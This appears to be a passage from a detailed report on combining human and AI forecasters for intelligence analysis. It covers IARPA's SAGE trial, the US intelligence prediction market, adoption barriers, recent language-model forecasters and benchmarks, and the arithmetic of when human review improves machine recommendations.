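SAGE then pooled the forecasts, keeping only the most recent 40% of human forecasts on each question and giving newer ones more weight. It also favoured people who had good records, updated often in small steps, or wrote longer justifications. In the best-performing version, a machine forecast counted as much as eight forecasters of average skill on time-series questions and four on other questions.

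This is a good way to set a machine's weight when there is little history to learn it from. If 24 average forecasters have current estimates on a time-series question, the machine gets 8/32, or a quarter, of the total weight. If only two people have answered, it gets 8/10. The machine therefore gets the most weight when the fewest people have answered, which is also when Tiwari and colleagues later found that language models added the most.

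### Where the 10 percent came from

The best official SAGE forecast had a Brier score of 0.3065 on the 0-to-2 scale, 9.8% lower than the best control forecast's 0.3398. The gap was about an eighth of a standard deviation. Each side could submit up to 40 official versions of its forecast, and these scores are for each side's best. Choosing the best version after the results are known makes both sides look better, and it is hard to tell which side benefits more. The gap was slightly smaller among the experimental versions, where teams could try riskier ideas (0.3052 against 0.3325).

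In its summary of the programme, IARPA claims a "10 percent increase in accuracy over baseline" and better performance than the state of the art for human-only systems. The figure matches SAGE's lead over the control entry. The trial did not show that adding machines to a crowd made it 10% more accurate, because SAGE's winning entry used the control group's forecasts as well as those of its own participants. It could draw on 1,085 people, compared with 538 for the control entry.

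Benjamin and colleagues reran the season's data to see how much of the 0.0333 gap each ingredient explained.

| Forecast | Gain over best control | Share of the gap |
|---|---|---|
| Control group's forecasts, pooled by SAGE's rule | 0.010 | 31% |
| Control and SAGE participants' forecasts, pooled by SAGE's rule | 0.032 | 97% |
| The same, with machine forecasts added | 0.033 | 100% |

Nearly a third of SAGE's advantage over the control group came from pooling the control group's own forecasts better. The team thinks this was mainly because its pooling rule pushed probabilities less far towards 0% or 100%, especially early in the season. Two-thirds came from adding SAGE's participants. The machine forecasts, added last, improved the score by roughly 0.001, or about 0.3% of the control group's score.

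That breakdown probably understates what the models contributed. Of SAGE's 547 participants, 357 were in groups that could see model forecasts, so some of the models' information had already entered the pool through people's forecasts. The breakdown cannot separate the benefit of a larger crowd from the benefit of a better-informed one. It also depends on the order of the steps, because the component added last is credited only with what the others have not already contributed. If the team had first added the machine forecasts to the control group's forecasts, the machines' share might have been larger.

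The control group that IARPA used as a baseline fell short of the best that a human-only system could do. It consisted of paid online workers, whereas the Good Judgment Project's best results relied on superforecasters. SAGE's pooling rule would also have improved the control group's score without any machine forecasts.

### Who gains from seeing the model's forecast?

In a separate analysis, Benjamin and colleagues looked only at questions for which their strongest model was available. Pooled forecasts from people who could see model forecasts scored 6% better than pooled forecasts from people who couldn't. Adding machine forecasts to the pool improved the score by a further 2 to 3%. Both results favour using the models, but neither was statistically significant on its own.

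The 6% is the effect of machine advice on a group's combined forecast. It is not part of the 10% gap, and it does not mean that the typical person improved by 6%. The table shows individual scores, which look quite different. They are given in standard deviations from the average for each question, which corrects for some questions being harder than others. Lower scores are better, and the last column gives the score that separates the best quarter from the rest.

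| Group | People | Mean | Median | Best quarter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control: no charts or models | 538 | −0.021 | −0.259 | −0.486 |
| Charts and news | 190 | 0.051 | −0.156 | −0.472 |
| Charts, news and model forecast | 158 | 0.039 | −0.198 | −0.537 |
| The same, with an adjustable model | 199 | 0.002 | −0.196 | −0.508 |

The control group had the best mean and median. Those who saw the model's forecast did better than the control group only if they were skilled forecasters, and their advantage was largest on questions with charts (−0.618, against −0.545 for the control). Because SAGE's rule gave skilled people more weight, this may explain how a group's combined forecast could improve when its average member did not. The control group used a different platform, however, which may account for some of its lead.

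Earlier experiments on algorithm aversion had found that people accept an algorithm more readily if they can alter its output a little. SAGE tested this idea in forecasting with an adjustable model, but participants hardly ever used the controls, so the trial provides little evidence about whether the idea works there. It does suggest that building such controls may be wasted effort unless users have a reason to use them.

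Training looked more promising. The team randomly assigned participants to take a half-hour cartoon course or read popular articles about forecasting. The course covered probability, how the models worked and the dangers of trusting them too much or too little. Those who took it were more accurate afterwards by 0.56 standard deviations. The team had checked the two groups for differences beforehand. An animated version of the course worked better than a static one. The 0.56 figure measures differences between individual forecasters, so it is not comparable with the eighth of a standard deviation that separated SAGE from the control. However, giving an analyst half an hour of training costs much less than building a new model.

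#### Similar scores, different mistakes

Across 153 questions that both models and people answered, the two main time-series models beat the average human forecast but fell slightly short of the best pooled human forecast. A few very large errors partly explain the shortfall, and many of these came from faulty data. For example, some official sources revised historical figures when they updated their data, and the software could not detect the changes.

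The better model and the pooled human forecast tended to do well on different questions (their scores had a correlation of only 0.3), which favours combining them. The scores don't reflect whether a forecast was too high or too low, so this correlation is not comparable with the error correlations of language models.

If people and models fail on different questions, a programme could give each the questions it forecasts best. The team tried to predict which those were from features of the questions and data, but found no clear pattern. Late in the season, a machine-learning model could predict which machine forecasts would beat the human pool with an accuracy of 0.60, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. It did better, at 0.69, at identifying machine forecasts that would do worse than spreading the probability evenly over the answers. Filtering out bad machine forecasts therefore looks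 more feasible than dividing all the questions between people and machines, though the season ended before anyone could try it.

### More questions for the same people

Benjamin and colleagues conclude that the main benefit of a hybrid system is scale. With a fixed number of forecasters, each new question leaves fewer people to forecast the others. The team simulated this by deleting random groups of people from the data. The pooled forecasts became less accurate as the crowd shrank, but accuracy fell less when the pool included machine forecasts.

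SAGE also improved scores by recommending questions to each participant based on their past accuracy and interests. By the end of the trial, scores were up to 7% better than with a list sorted by date and popularity. In a simulation, the team periodically dropped the least accurate forecasters and capped the number of forecasts on popular questions. This improved the score from 0.397 to 0.375 with only 38% of the original forecasts. Removing 38% of forecasts at random instead worsened the score to 0.402. These figures come from simple averages of human forecasts and involve no machine forecasts.

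Scale is probably a stronger reason than accuracy for an intelligence agency to use machine models. An analyst who covers eight countries can't keep 60 probabilities up to date, but a time-series model can update the ones about exchange rates or oil output every morning. However, the models were weakest on questions without a tidy data series, including many of the questions about coups and border clashes that such an analyst most needs help with. The team concluded that it had tried to cover too many questions and should have concentrated on a smaller set with good data. It also treats the size of the gain from scale as an open question.

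### The prediction market inside US intelligence

While IARPA was testing crowds of forecasters outside government, the US intelligence agencies also had their own. In 2010, IARPA and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence opened the Intelligence Community Prediction Market on a classified network, where participants traded contracts on events. For example, a contract might pay 100 points if North Korea tests a nuclear weapon by a given date. A price of 60 points would then imply about a 60% chance of a test. About 4,300 people made an estimated 190,000 forecasts.

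Stastny and Lehner (2018), in *Comparative evaluation of the forecast accuracy of analysis reports*, found that the market was more accurate than ordinary intelligence work. They took 99 forecasts from 41 analysis reports and posted the same questions on the market. Because the reports gave their forecasts in words instead of numbers, experienced analysts who had no part in the market read them and estimated the probabilities the words implied.

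The comparison has several weaknesses. *Too soon to tell if the US intelligence community prediction market is more accurate than intelligence reports* (2019) points out that market forecasters chose to take part and may already have been better at forecasting than their colleagues. They also received clear feedback on their accuracy. Analysts who write reports to a policymaker's deadline may have no chance to update them. Readers supplied the probabilities for the reports, so any misreading of "likely" counts against the report. The study makes a reasonable case for consulting the market, but it cannot show that the same analysts would forecast better if they traded contracts instead of writing reports.

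Canadian evidence suggests that conventional analysts can forecast well. In a 2014 study, David Mandel and Alan Barnes scored 1,514 forecasts from Canadian strategic intelligence reports. The analysts separated likely from unlikely events well and were well calibrated on the whole. Their main fault was underconfidence, which a simple later adjustment could largely correct. No crowd or model answered the same questions, so it is unknown whether one would have done better.

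According to Samotin and colleagues, ACE's forecasts were even more accurate than the US market's. Yet neither had much effect on intelligence reporting. One interviewee estimated that only 10 to 20 finished intelligence estimates had cited the market during its ten years. No interviewee knew of any attempt to use forecasts from ACE-style polls in finished reports, although the Good Judgment Project's training material circulated among analysts.

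The market also had no permanent owner. The National Intelligence Council, which produces the agencies' joint assessments, took responsibility for it and then handed it back to IARPA. IARPA's leaders decided that running a mature system was outside the agency's research remit. Funding ran out in 2020.

### Why adoption stalled

Samotin and colleagues interviewed 25 national security professionals between June 2021 and May 2022. They asked each person how forecasting projects could get past the research stage and grouped the answers by five possible obstacles.

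Fifteen of the 25 interviewees described bureaucratic obstacles. Analysts earned no credit for using the forecasts, and no agency was responsible for running analytic tools for all the others. A market also treats junior and senior analysts' views alike, which some managers may dislike. One interviewee thought that mid-level officials would fear a scoring system because "it would create accounts of where they were inaccurate".

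Fourteen interviewees mentioned a lack of interest among decision-makers. One argued that few major foreign policy choices depend on whether the chance of something is 20% or 40%, which seems too strong. Suppose that evacuating an embassy does a third as much harm as failing to evacuate it before an attack. Evacuation is then worthwhile if the chance of an attack is above about 33%, so 20% and 40% call for opposite decisions. The argument is stronger when the forecast is about an event that does not matter to policy, because even an accurate forecast then does not help decision-makers. Another interviewee thought that the platforms favoured questions with measurable answers over questions that mattered to policy.

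Twelve said analysts and officials did not know how accurate the forecasts were. One former sceptic had assumed the market was a pastime for people without enough to do.

Only two interviewees mentioned difficulty of use, and only two mentioned lack of transparency. The low number for transparency is surprising, because a market price comes with no explanation. But when the researchers asked what should accompany a crowd forecast in a report, most interviewees wanted a description of the method, and some wanted to know who the forecasters were. One said that readers struggled to interpret a probability without the reasoning behind it. Samotin and colleagues accept that transparency might have become a bigger issue if more people had used the tools. It could also matter more for a machine's forecast than for one made by human colleagues.

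Many interviewees thought that a senior champion could overcome much of this. One suggested that if a few crowd forecasts appeared in the President's daily intelligence briefing, other offices would want theirs to appear too. Sixty percent favoured requiring analysts to mention crowd forecasts and explain any disagreement with them. Opponents feared that this would become box-ticking. Applying the requirement only to large disagreements might avoid some of that, and would focus analysts on the cases where a second forecast is most informative.

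One interviewee believed that a few stories of accurate forecasts changing a senior official's decision would do more for adoption than any rigorous study. Mesch reports that SAGE's non-expert forecasters predicted in April that North Korea would test a missile before July, and that North Korea did so in May. But this was one question out of hundreds, and there is no sign that any official acted on the forecast.

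Most of the interviewees had previous links to forecasting projects, so they may have judged the tools more favourably than their colleagues would. They also gave opinions about causes, which the study could not test. The tiny number of citations is stronger evidence that adoption failed than the interviews are of why. All of this evidence concerns human crowds. Samotin and colleagues expect algorithmic tools to meet many of the same obstacles, which is plausible, but nobody has yet repeated the exercise with a machine forecaster.

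### What is still running in 2026?

After the classified market closed, the main forecasting platform serving US policy was a public one. It began as Foretell at Georgetown University and became INFER at the University of Maryland. RAND helped rebrand INFER in February 2024 and launched it as the RAND Forecasting Initiative that September (RAND, 2024). In May 2025, RAND still aimed to make it the world's leading crowd-forecasting enterprise on policy questions (RAND, 2025). The initiative has since closed. Its online archive lists 3,433 forecasters, 200,901 forecasts and 298 scored questions over seven seasons.

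Calls for agencies to adopt crowd forecasting have continued since the platforms ended. Stratman, Patel and Scannell wrote *Intelligence After Next* for MITRE, which had helped test the hybrid systems, and urged the agencies to take up a large crowd-forecasting platform. The Federation of American Scientists made a similar case to the Office of the Director of National Intelligence in *Collaborative Intelligence*. In May 2026, Stebbins, Dictus and Gistaro made a more modest proposal in *Aligning Forecasting Methods to Support Intelligence Community Analytic Tradecraft*, presenting forecasting as an addition to methods that analysts already use, such as scenario planning and red teaming (in which a group argues the adversary's side). Agencies may accept this more easily because it does not ask senior analysts to defer to a crowd.

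Britain went further towards regular use. The Economist's *How spooks are turning to superforecasting in the Cosmic Bazaar* (2021) describes Cosmic Bazaar, a government forecasting tournament that opened in April 2020, with civil servants, diplomats, police officers and spies among its users. Its questions included a possible Chinese invasion of Taiwan and the extent of Arctic sea ice. By February 2023, according to INFER (2023), Cosmic Bazaar had 2,000 forecasters from 41 government departments and several allied countries. INFER and Cosmic Bazaar were about to put the same science and technology questions to their own forecasters and compare the answers.

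Unlike the American market, Cosmic Bazaar was run by an office whose job was analysis, that of the Professional Head of Intelligence Assessment. The office is part of the Joint Intelligence Organisation, which writes most of the assessments that senior British officials agree for ministers. This connection does not show that the forecasts influenced those assessments. It is not publicly clear whether the tournament is still running in late 2026.

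British assessments also express probability in words. The UK government's *Explaining uncertainty in UK intelligence assessment* says that analysts use terms such as "unlikely" because a figure like 55% could seem more precise than the evidence allows. A published scale shows roughly which probabilities each term covers. Using words is sensible for readers, but it hides small improvements. When a hybrid system moves a forecast by three percentage points, the word will often stay the same, even if changes of that size would noticeably improve the Brier score over hundreds of questions. An agency could keep the words in its reports and still record the numbers behind them, which would let it score its analysts' forecasts and combine them with a model's.

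Britain's Joint Intelligence Organisation and its signals intelligence agency, GCHQ, commissioned CETaS's *AI and Strategic Decision-Making* (2024), which examines how analysts should present AI-enriched intelligence to senior decision-makers. That is quite different from feeding a model's probabilities into a forecasting platform. There is no public evidence that any intelligence agency does the latter in 2026, though a classified system could exist.

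Technology is no longer the main constraint on adoption. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, reports that AI forecasters now equal or beat the best humans on traditional forecasting questions, and that hiring a team of superforecasters used to cost thousands of dollars and take weeks. An agency that wants a second opinion on a border clash no longer has to recruit and pay a crowd for eight months, as SAGE did, but it still needs an office to run the system and an official who wants the forecast.

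## What can people still add when AI forecasts about as well as experts?

The AI forecasters that now rival the best human forecasters are programs built around a language model. Because they read the news, they can answer questions about coups and ceasefires that SAGE's time-series models could barely handle. If such a program is as accurate as a team of professionals, an agency may reasonably ask what its analysts' forecasts still add.

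### How a language-model forecaster works

*AIA Forecaster* describes a system built by a research lab at the investment firm Bridgewater. If asked about a border clash, for example, the model first searches for evidence, writing its own queries, reading the results and deciding what to look up next, much as an analyst would. Brier scores in this section run from 0 to 1, and lower is better. On 64 prediction-market questions that were still open when the system answered them, it scored 0.100 with search and 0.361 without. Without current news, the model did worse than someone who always says 50%, who would score 0.25. The market prices scored 0.111, but 64 questions are too few to show whether the system forecasts better than the market.

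The system runs the search ten times from scratch because single runs are erratic. One run may miss a key report, and another may start from the wrong base rate. Averaging the ten answers removes some of this noise.

The system then reconciles the ten answers. A supervising model lists the points on which the ten runs disagree, searches for facts that would settle them, and proposes a new forecast. The system uses that forecast only if the supervisor's confidence in the change is high, and otherwise keeps the plain average. On 498 questions from ForecastBench, a public benchmark, this method scored 0.1125, compared with 0.1140 for the plain average (lower is better). Having another copy of the model read all ten answers and choose a final probability scored 0.1168, because the model gave too much weight to outlying answers.

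The last step is calibration. Language models' forecasts tend to be too close to 50%, such as 60% when the evidence supports 85%, so the system moves its forecasts closer to 0% or 100%. The complete system scored 0.1076 on the ForecastBench questions, and the median superforecaster forecast scored 0.1110, a difference chance could easily explain. The events had already happened when the system was tested, and about 1.65% of search results leaked later information. The leaks probably didn't matter much, since replacing the system's forecast with 50% on every heavily affected question barely changed its score.

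### How close are the machines to the best people?

Metaculus's comparison of bots with professional forecasters is probably the fairest, because nobody knows the answers when the forecasts are made. In spring 2026, 173 bots answered 297 questions, and ten professional forecasters answered 99 of them. The bots could not see the professionals' forecasts. Metaculus chose the ten best bots by their results on the other questions, so luck on the shared questions did not affect the selection. It then pooled each team's forecasts, using the median for yes-or-no questions.

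On a yes-or-no question, the bot team's score is 100 × ln(b/p), where b is the probability the bots gave to the actual outcome and p is the probability the professionals gave it. A score of zero means the teams did equally well. If the professionals gave the actual outcome 50% and the bots gave it 41%, the bots score about −20.

| Season | Bot team's average score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
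| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1 |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| Q2 2025 | −20.03 | −28.63 to −11.41 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.87 to 2.37 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | includes zero (p = 0.935) |

As late as Q2 2025, Metaculus found no clear trend in the gap between professional forecasters and AI. The gap then nearly closed within a year. In *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, Wilson (2026) reports that the professionals led by 0.26 points per question, far too little to distinguish from luck. The change since spring is also too small to count as further progress.

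Individual professionals still look stronger than individual bots. Nine of the ten professionals beat every bot in spring, and four did in summer. The professional and bot teams scored closer together than their individual members did, so pooling seems to have helped the bots more. But pooling helps only up to a point. Wilson found that a team of all 274 summer bots scored −12.08, so an agency that buys machine forecasts should choose a few good ones.

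Better language models explain only some of the improvement. Metaculus enters its own simple bots, which give a model a news summary and a standard prompt. One of these finished first among the bots in Q1 2025, but none reached the top ten in spring 2026. This suggests that the research system built around the model now matters a good deal.

#### ForecastBench and the price on the screen

ForecastBench draws half its questions from datasets, such as share prices and counts of conflict events, and half from prediction markets and forecasting platforms. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The best of these (p = 0.41), from Cassi AI, was also the first AI system to rank above the superforecasters on market questions.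 The institute considers these questions the better test of human-like skill because they often concern one-off events.

The superforecasters in this comparison made their forecasts in July 2024, and the institute adjusts statistically for the different questions that AI systems have answered since. It acknowledges that this adjustment becomes less reliable over time, and it planned a new human round for autumn 2026. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* adds that the superforecasters worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts, whereas they normally discuss questions in teams and revise often. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' work, so it has an interest in the answer, but the objection is fair.

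Good Judgment's other objection is that a system can do quite well on market questions by repeating the price it is shown. Participants see each of these questions with a price from ten days before the forecast is due, and Good Judgment notes that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it saw.

*The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) measures how much the market price improves forecasts on ForecastBench. On the benchmark's index, higher is better and always answering 50% scores 50. ForecastBench's own basic models scored 51.5 without the market price and 68.1 with it. Submitting the price unchanged would have scored 70.9. Of 527 entries, 442 did significantly worse than the market, and none demonstrably beat it once Dominus allowed for the number of tests.

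This is a serious problem for most of the leaderboard but a lesser one for the claim of parity, because the superforecasters saw the prices too. They scored 75.6 and Cassi's system scored 76.6, so both probably added something of their own. The larger worry for an intelligence desk is that most of its questions have no market price. *AIA Forecaster* offers some reassurance, because its system beat the price on ForecastBench's 76 market questions even without seeing it (0.085 against about 0.096).

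#### The Metaculus Cup

People and programs also compete in the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal contest of about fifty questions, such as "Will the US attack Iran?" (Astral Codex Ten, *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, July 2026). In spring 2026, humans took the first two places and an AI from the company Preseen came third. In September, AI systems took the top two places, the first time an AI had won (AFP, *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future*, October 2026).

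With so few questions and so many entrants, luck strongly affects who wins. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) compares such results to exhibition matches. De Neufville, a superforecaster who also works with Preseen, thought a year earlier that language models could not compete with the best people, but he now thinks they are close. The Cup alone would not establish parity, but it agrees with the Metaculus team comparison, which is much harder to win by luck. There is now good evidence for rough parity on short-range public questions, but not for a clear AI lead.

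### What does a hybrid gain now?

Even when AI forecasts about as well as people, combining their forecasts can improve accuracy if they make different mistakes. The best evidence that a strong AI system adds something is still that a mix of *AIA Forecaster* and prices from busy markets beat either alone. The AI's share of the mix was about a third, with a 95% interval of 12% to 47%, so giving it some weight was clearly justified. But a market price combines many people's bets, some probably placed by programs, so it is a poor stand-in for an analyst or a small team.

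Nobody appears to have published a 2026 test of whether professionals and top bots together forecast better than either group alone. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* recommends combining superforecasters with AI, which is plausible, but it offers no such test. Metaculus has both teams' forecasts on the same 99 questions but has not reported a score for a mixed team.

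Its published figures do allow a rough estimate for the simplest mix. Let *s* be the bot team's score on a yes-or-no question, divided by 100. The average of the two teams' probabilities would then score, relative to the professionals,

*s*/2 + ln cosh(*s*/2), which is at most *s*/2 + *s*²/8.

The first term is the loss from moving halfway towards a weaker team's forecasts. The second is the gain from averaging, which grows as the teams' forecasts diverge. In spring 2026 *s* averaged −0.0125, and the width of the interval implies a standard deviation of about 0.18. By averaging, the professionals would therefore have lost about 0.6 points and gained at most 0.4. Numeric questions use a slightly different formula, but they would change the result by only a few tenths of a point.

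In Q2 2025 the standard deviation was about 0.42, so the benefit of averaging could have reached 2.7 points, but the bots were so much weaker that the loss would have been 10 points. Since then the bots have become accurate enough to include in an average, but they also differ less from the professionals. A better rule than averaging might gain more, for example by extremizing if the two teams rely on different evidence. Metaculus could test this on the forecasts it already has.

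One other kind of hybrid is well suited to the present because it works best when people and machine are about equally accurate. *The hybrid confirmation tree* (2026) examines a rule in which a person and a model each make a yes-or-no call. If they disagree, a second person decides. Suppose that the model and both people are each right 80% of the time and that their errors are independent. The rule is then right about 90% of the time and needs the second person on only 32% of questions. If the model is instead right 90% of the time and each person 70%, the rule is right 87% of the time, which is worse than the model alone.

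The study applied the rule to forecasts by 111 people on 52 questions from IARPA's hybrid competition, and by 500 people on 422 ForecastBench cases. The forecasters were not teams of professionals. The rule also treats a 55% forecast and a 95% forecast as the same "yes", so it may be better suited to deciding whether to raise an alert than to producing a probability for a report.

#### When people forecast with a chatbot

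The best-known experiment on AI advice to human forecasters is *AI-Augmented Predictions* (2024), in which Schoenegger, Park and colleagues gave 991 people six forecasting questions. Some could consult an assistant based on GPT-4 Turbo that followed superforecasters' methods, and others had a version designed to be overconfident and neglect base rates. A control group had an older chatbot that gave no probabilities. Both GPT-4 assistants improved accuracy by 24% to 28% compared with the control group.

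Oddly, bad advice helped about as much as good advice. One unusual question heavily affected the results, and without it the good assistant had a clearer lead (41% against 29%). The experiment showed that people using the assistant forecast better than people using a weaker chatbot. It did not show that people improved on the assistant's own forecasts, and the models are now long out of date.

Ming (2026), in *Human Capital, Not Model Benchmarks, Predicts Hybrid Intelligence in Forecasting*, compares people, AI and the two together. This pilot study had 26 three-person teams, 12 without AI and 14 with it. Each team discussed ten questions from the prediction market Polymarket, and each member then entered a forecast. Four language models, ranging from a small open one to Gemini 3 Pro, answered the same questions on their own.

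Ming afterwards grouped the people with AI by how they had used it. "Automators" mostly adopted its answer, "Validators" used it to check a guess they had already made, and "Cyborgs" reasoned back and forth with it.

| Forecaster | People | Brier score × 100 |
|---|---|---|
| People without AI | 35 | 14.7 |
| Automators | 24 | 10.4 |
| Validators | 9 | 31.7 |
| Cyborgs | 9 | 3.8 |
| AI alone (average of four models) | – | 5.5 |
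| Market price | – | 3.5 |

The Cyborgs scored better than every model alone (the best scored 4.6), which suggests synergy, but there were only nine of them and their advantage over the average model was only marginally significant (p = 0.06). Weighted by group size, the people with AI averaged about 13.6, slightly better than people without AI and far worse than the AI alone. An agency that gave every analyst a chatbot could expect a similar average, because it would not know in advance which analysts would be Cyborgs.

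The Validators' score is alarming, because many organisations would want their analysts to work that way, and a forecaster who always said 50% would have scored 25. But the evidence is weak. Nobody assigned people to a way of working, so the Validators may have been poor forecasters anyway. People in the same team discussed the same questions, so nine people provide less evidence than nine independent forecasters would. The Cyborgs were more curious, more aware that they might be wrong and better at seeing other points of view, but these differences are so large that they need replication before anyone uses the traits to select analysts. Ming presents the results as preliminary and is preparing a larger study.

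The Validators had to combine their own judgements with the model's themselves, and according to Ming, they used the model to reinforce their guesses when they should have been questioning them. Their poor scores are therefore not a reason to stop recording an independent human judgement first and then using a fixed rule to pool it with the machine's.

### What might analysts know that the machine doesn't?

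The most obvious thing people might add is secret or local knowledge. AIA Forecaster's results with and without search show how much a forecast depends on evidence, so an analyst with a source in a rebel group ought to beat a program that can't see the source's reports. No public experiment has tested this, and all the comparisons above used public questions and gave neither side secret information.

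Human forecasters have a shrinking advantage in local knowledge that has been published, because AI systems can read it too. de Neufville reports that Preseen's system read Ethiopian election results in Amharic and followed Vatican newsletters for news of the Pope's travel. He used to think that people's feel for how events usually unfold gave them an important edge. He now suspects that they often rely on it because they lack time for analysis that a program can do in half an hour. If an agency ran such a program on its classified network, the program could also read secret reports. Analysts would then have an advantage only in knowing things nobody has written down, such as a liaison officer's impression that a general was bluffing.

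People also choose the questions. The tests measure how well a forecaster answers questions that someone else has selected and defined. Good Judgment takes its topics from decision-makers so that the forecasts are useful to them. Commanders also want to know how their own choices would change the odds. Alexander lists such conditional forecasts among the remaining challenges for AI, and it is unclear how far accuracy on ordinary questions carries over to them. Analysts may well be better at picking questions, but nobody has compared them with a program that proposes its own.

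The evidence that people can add value by spotting a changed situation is thin and mixed. Good Judgment cites the collapse of Silicon Valley Bank in 2023, when market prices shifted towards an end to US interest-rate rises. Superforecasters barely changed their forecasts, and were right. It also cites a Financial Times test on US interest-rate decisions, in which an AI system matched the market but relied heavily on market-based trackers. Before the September 2025 cut, superforecasters put its probability at 100%, while the market's forecast was in the low 90s and the AI's dipped below 90%. At 92%, the market's Brier score would have been 0.0064, so the superforecasters gained very little by being certain. These are a few cases about one central bank, chosen by a company with a commercial interest in the results.

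In spring 2026, the professionals on Metaculus beat the bots on 64% of questions, but many of the bots' wins were by larger margins. This is slight evidence against the idea that people mainly contribute by catching rare upsets, since one would then expect them to win less often but by larger margins. Language models can also read about a change before it appears in any data series. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (Xu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) gives policy announcements and outbreak reports as examples.

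Deception is the least studied of these and perhaps the most important in defence. An adversary who knows that an agency uses a news-reading program has a reason to plant stories for it to find. Xu and colleagues review evidence that small changes to the input can alter a language model's forecast, and AIA Forecaster's models gave outlying opinions too much weight. Both findings suggest that a planted report could distort a forecast. But people fall for planted reports too, and none of the forecasting tests above exposed people or programs to deliberate deception, so we can't assume that an analyst will catch what the program misses.

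For now, people can catch simpler failures. De Neufville says that AI forecasters sometimes misapply probability, are too confident, or cannot open web pages that humans can read. For example, an analyst who notices that the program never opened a relevant foreign ministry statement has a good reason to override its forecast. These faults are likely to become rarer as the systems improve.

### Does parity hold for war and conflict?

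None of the headline results answers this. Metaculus's spring questions ranged from geopolitics to sport, and Metaculus broke down the results by question format, not topic. The bots scored −2.51 on 63 yes-or-no questions, −5.02 on 9 multiple-choice questions and +3.47 on 21 numeric ones. The border analyst's question is a yes-or-no question. The professionals were slightly ahead on those, but Metaculus warns that the groups are too small to support firm conclusions.

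ForecastBench includes counts of conflict events, but the Forecasting Research Institute reports them together with share prices and economic data. Forecasting such a count is different from judging whether a particular government will order an attack. A forecaster can project the count from a long run of past values, but the attack may depend on a decision that a few people have not yet made. AIA Forecaster gives a single overall score for its busy-market questions, which covered politics, economics and technology. Tiwari and colleagues scored conflict questions separately, but had too few of them to draw a firm conclusion.

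An agency will therefore have to compare its analysts with a bot on its own conflict questions. If the scores varied as much as Metaculus's did in spring 2026, the agency would need about 100 questions for an 80% chance of detecting a five-point gap, and about 2,600 for the same chance of detecting a one-point gap. A desk that closes 20 questions a quarter would need about 15 months to test for the five-point gap and more than 30 years to test for the one-point gap.

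## When does a human reviewer improve on the machine's advice?

Most of the gains described so far came from formulas that combined separate estimates, but a targeting officer usually sees the software's recommendation and then decides whether to follow it. The largest bodies of evidence on this kind of review come from civilian work, mainly medicine and supply planning.

### What 106 experiments found

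Vaccaro and colleagues collected 106 experiments, with 370 comparisons, published between January 2020 and June 2023 that measured people alone, an AI alone and the two together. On average, the combination did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone (95% interval 0.53 to 0.74), but 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever of the two was better alone.

The table breaks down the second result. Negative figures mean that the combination did worse than the better of the human or AI alone.

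| Comparisons | Number | Combination against the better one alone (Hedges' *g*, in standard deviations) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 370 | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| Decision tasks | 336 | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| Creation tasks | 34 | 0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |
| People better alone | 121 | 0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| AI better alone | 249 | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

In decision tasks, people chose between options or gave a number, as a reviewer of targets or forecasts does. Creation tasks, such as writing a summary, are closer to drafting a plan, but there is little evidence on them.

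The last two rows matter most. When people were better than the AI, the combination beat both. When the AI was better, letting people decide lost some of that advantage. The team suggests that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when the AI is wrong. This is plausible, though the experiments did not test it directly. If it is right, a reviewer who improves on the current software may make the results less accurate once a newer version outperforms the reviewer.

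In nearly all the experiments, a person saw the AI's output and then decided, so these results are evidence about advice and have very little bearing on pooling. The results also varied widely around the average. Among decision tasks scored by accuracy, the combination beat both the human alone and the AI alone in 140 of 315 comparisons.

The AI was also old. Many experiments used simple statistical models, and the loss with those was 0.59, compared with close to zero for deep learning. The average improved from −0.56 for experiments published in 2020 to 0.11 for those published in 2023, although the 2023 figure could easily be due to chance. Better AI seemed like it might solve the problem.

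The team's 2026 update on generative AI makes that less likely. Its average loss of 0.35 comes from an almost entirely different set of experiments, and the loss was still 0.20 after Vaccaro and colleagues removed outliers. However, only 54 experiments measured the AI alone, and AI agents did the searching and data extraction, with only small human checks. The update also includes only peer-reviewed work, so it probably misses the newest models.

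### The arithmetic of overriding

A reviewer who accepts every recommendation leaves the machine's accuracy unchanged. Reviewers improve accuracy only if their overrides correct more errors than they create.

Suppose the software flags 100 buildings as command posts and is right about 90. The reviewing officer rejects 6 of the 10 wrong identifications and 9 of the 90 correct ones. Although he catches 60% of the errors and rejects only 10% of the correct identifications, accuracy falls from 90% to 87% because there are nine times as many correct identifications as wrong ones.

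In general, let *a* be the machine's accuracy, *c* the share of its errors that the reviewer corrects, and *w* the share of its correct answers that he wrongly reverses. Accuracy after review is

*a* + *c*(1 − *a*) − *wa*,

so review raises accuracy only if *c*/*w* is greater than *a*/(1 − *a*). With a machine that is right 90% of the time, the reviewer must be more than nine times as likely to reject a wrong answer as a right one. The officer is only six times as likely (60% against 10%). Put another way, more than half of his overrides must be right, and only 6 of his 15 were.

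The same officer would be useful with a worse machine.

| Machine's accuracy | Errors corrected per 100 | Correct answers reversed per 100 | Accuracy after review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 18 | 7 | 81% |
| 80% | 12 | 8 | 84% |
| 90% | 6 | 9 | 87% |
| 95% | 3 | 9.5 | 88.5% |
| 99% | 0.6 | 9.9 | 89.7% |

The officer stops helping once the machine's accuracy reaches about 86%. The table assumes that he spots the same share of errors at every level of machine accuracy. A better machine's remaining errors may be harder to spot, which would make him even less useful. The formula also assumes only two possible answers. If the officer has to say what the building is, he can reject a wrong identification and replace it with another wrong one.

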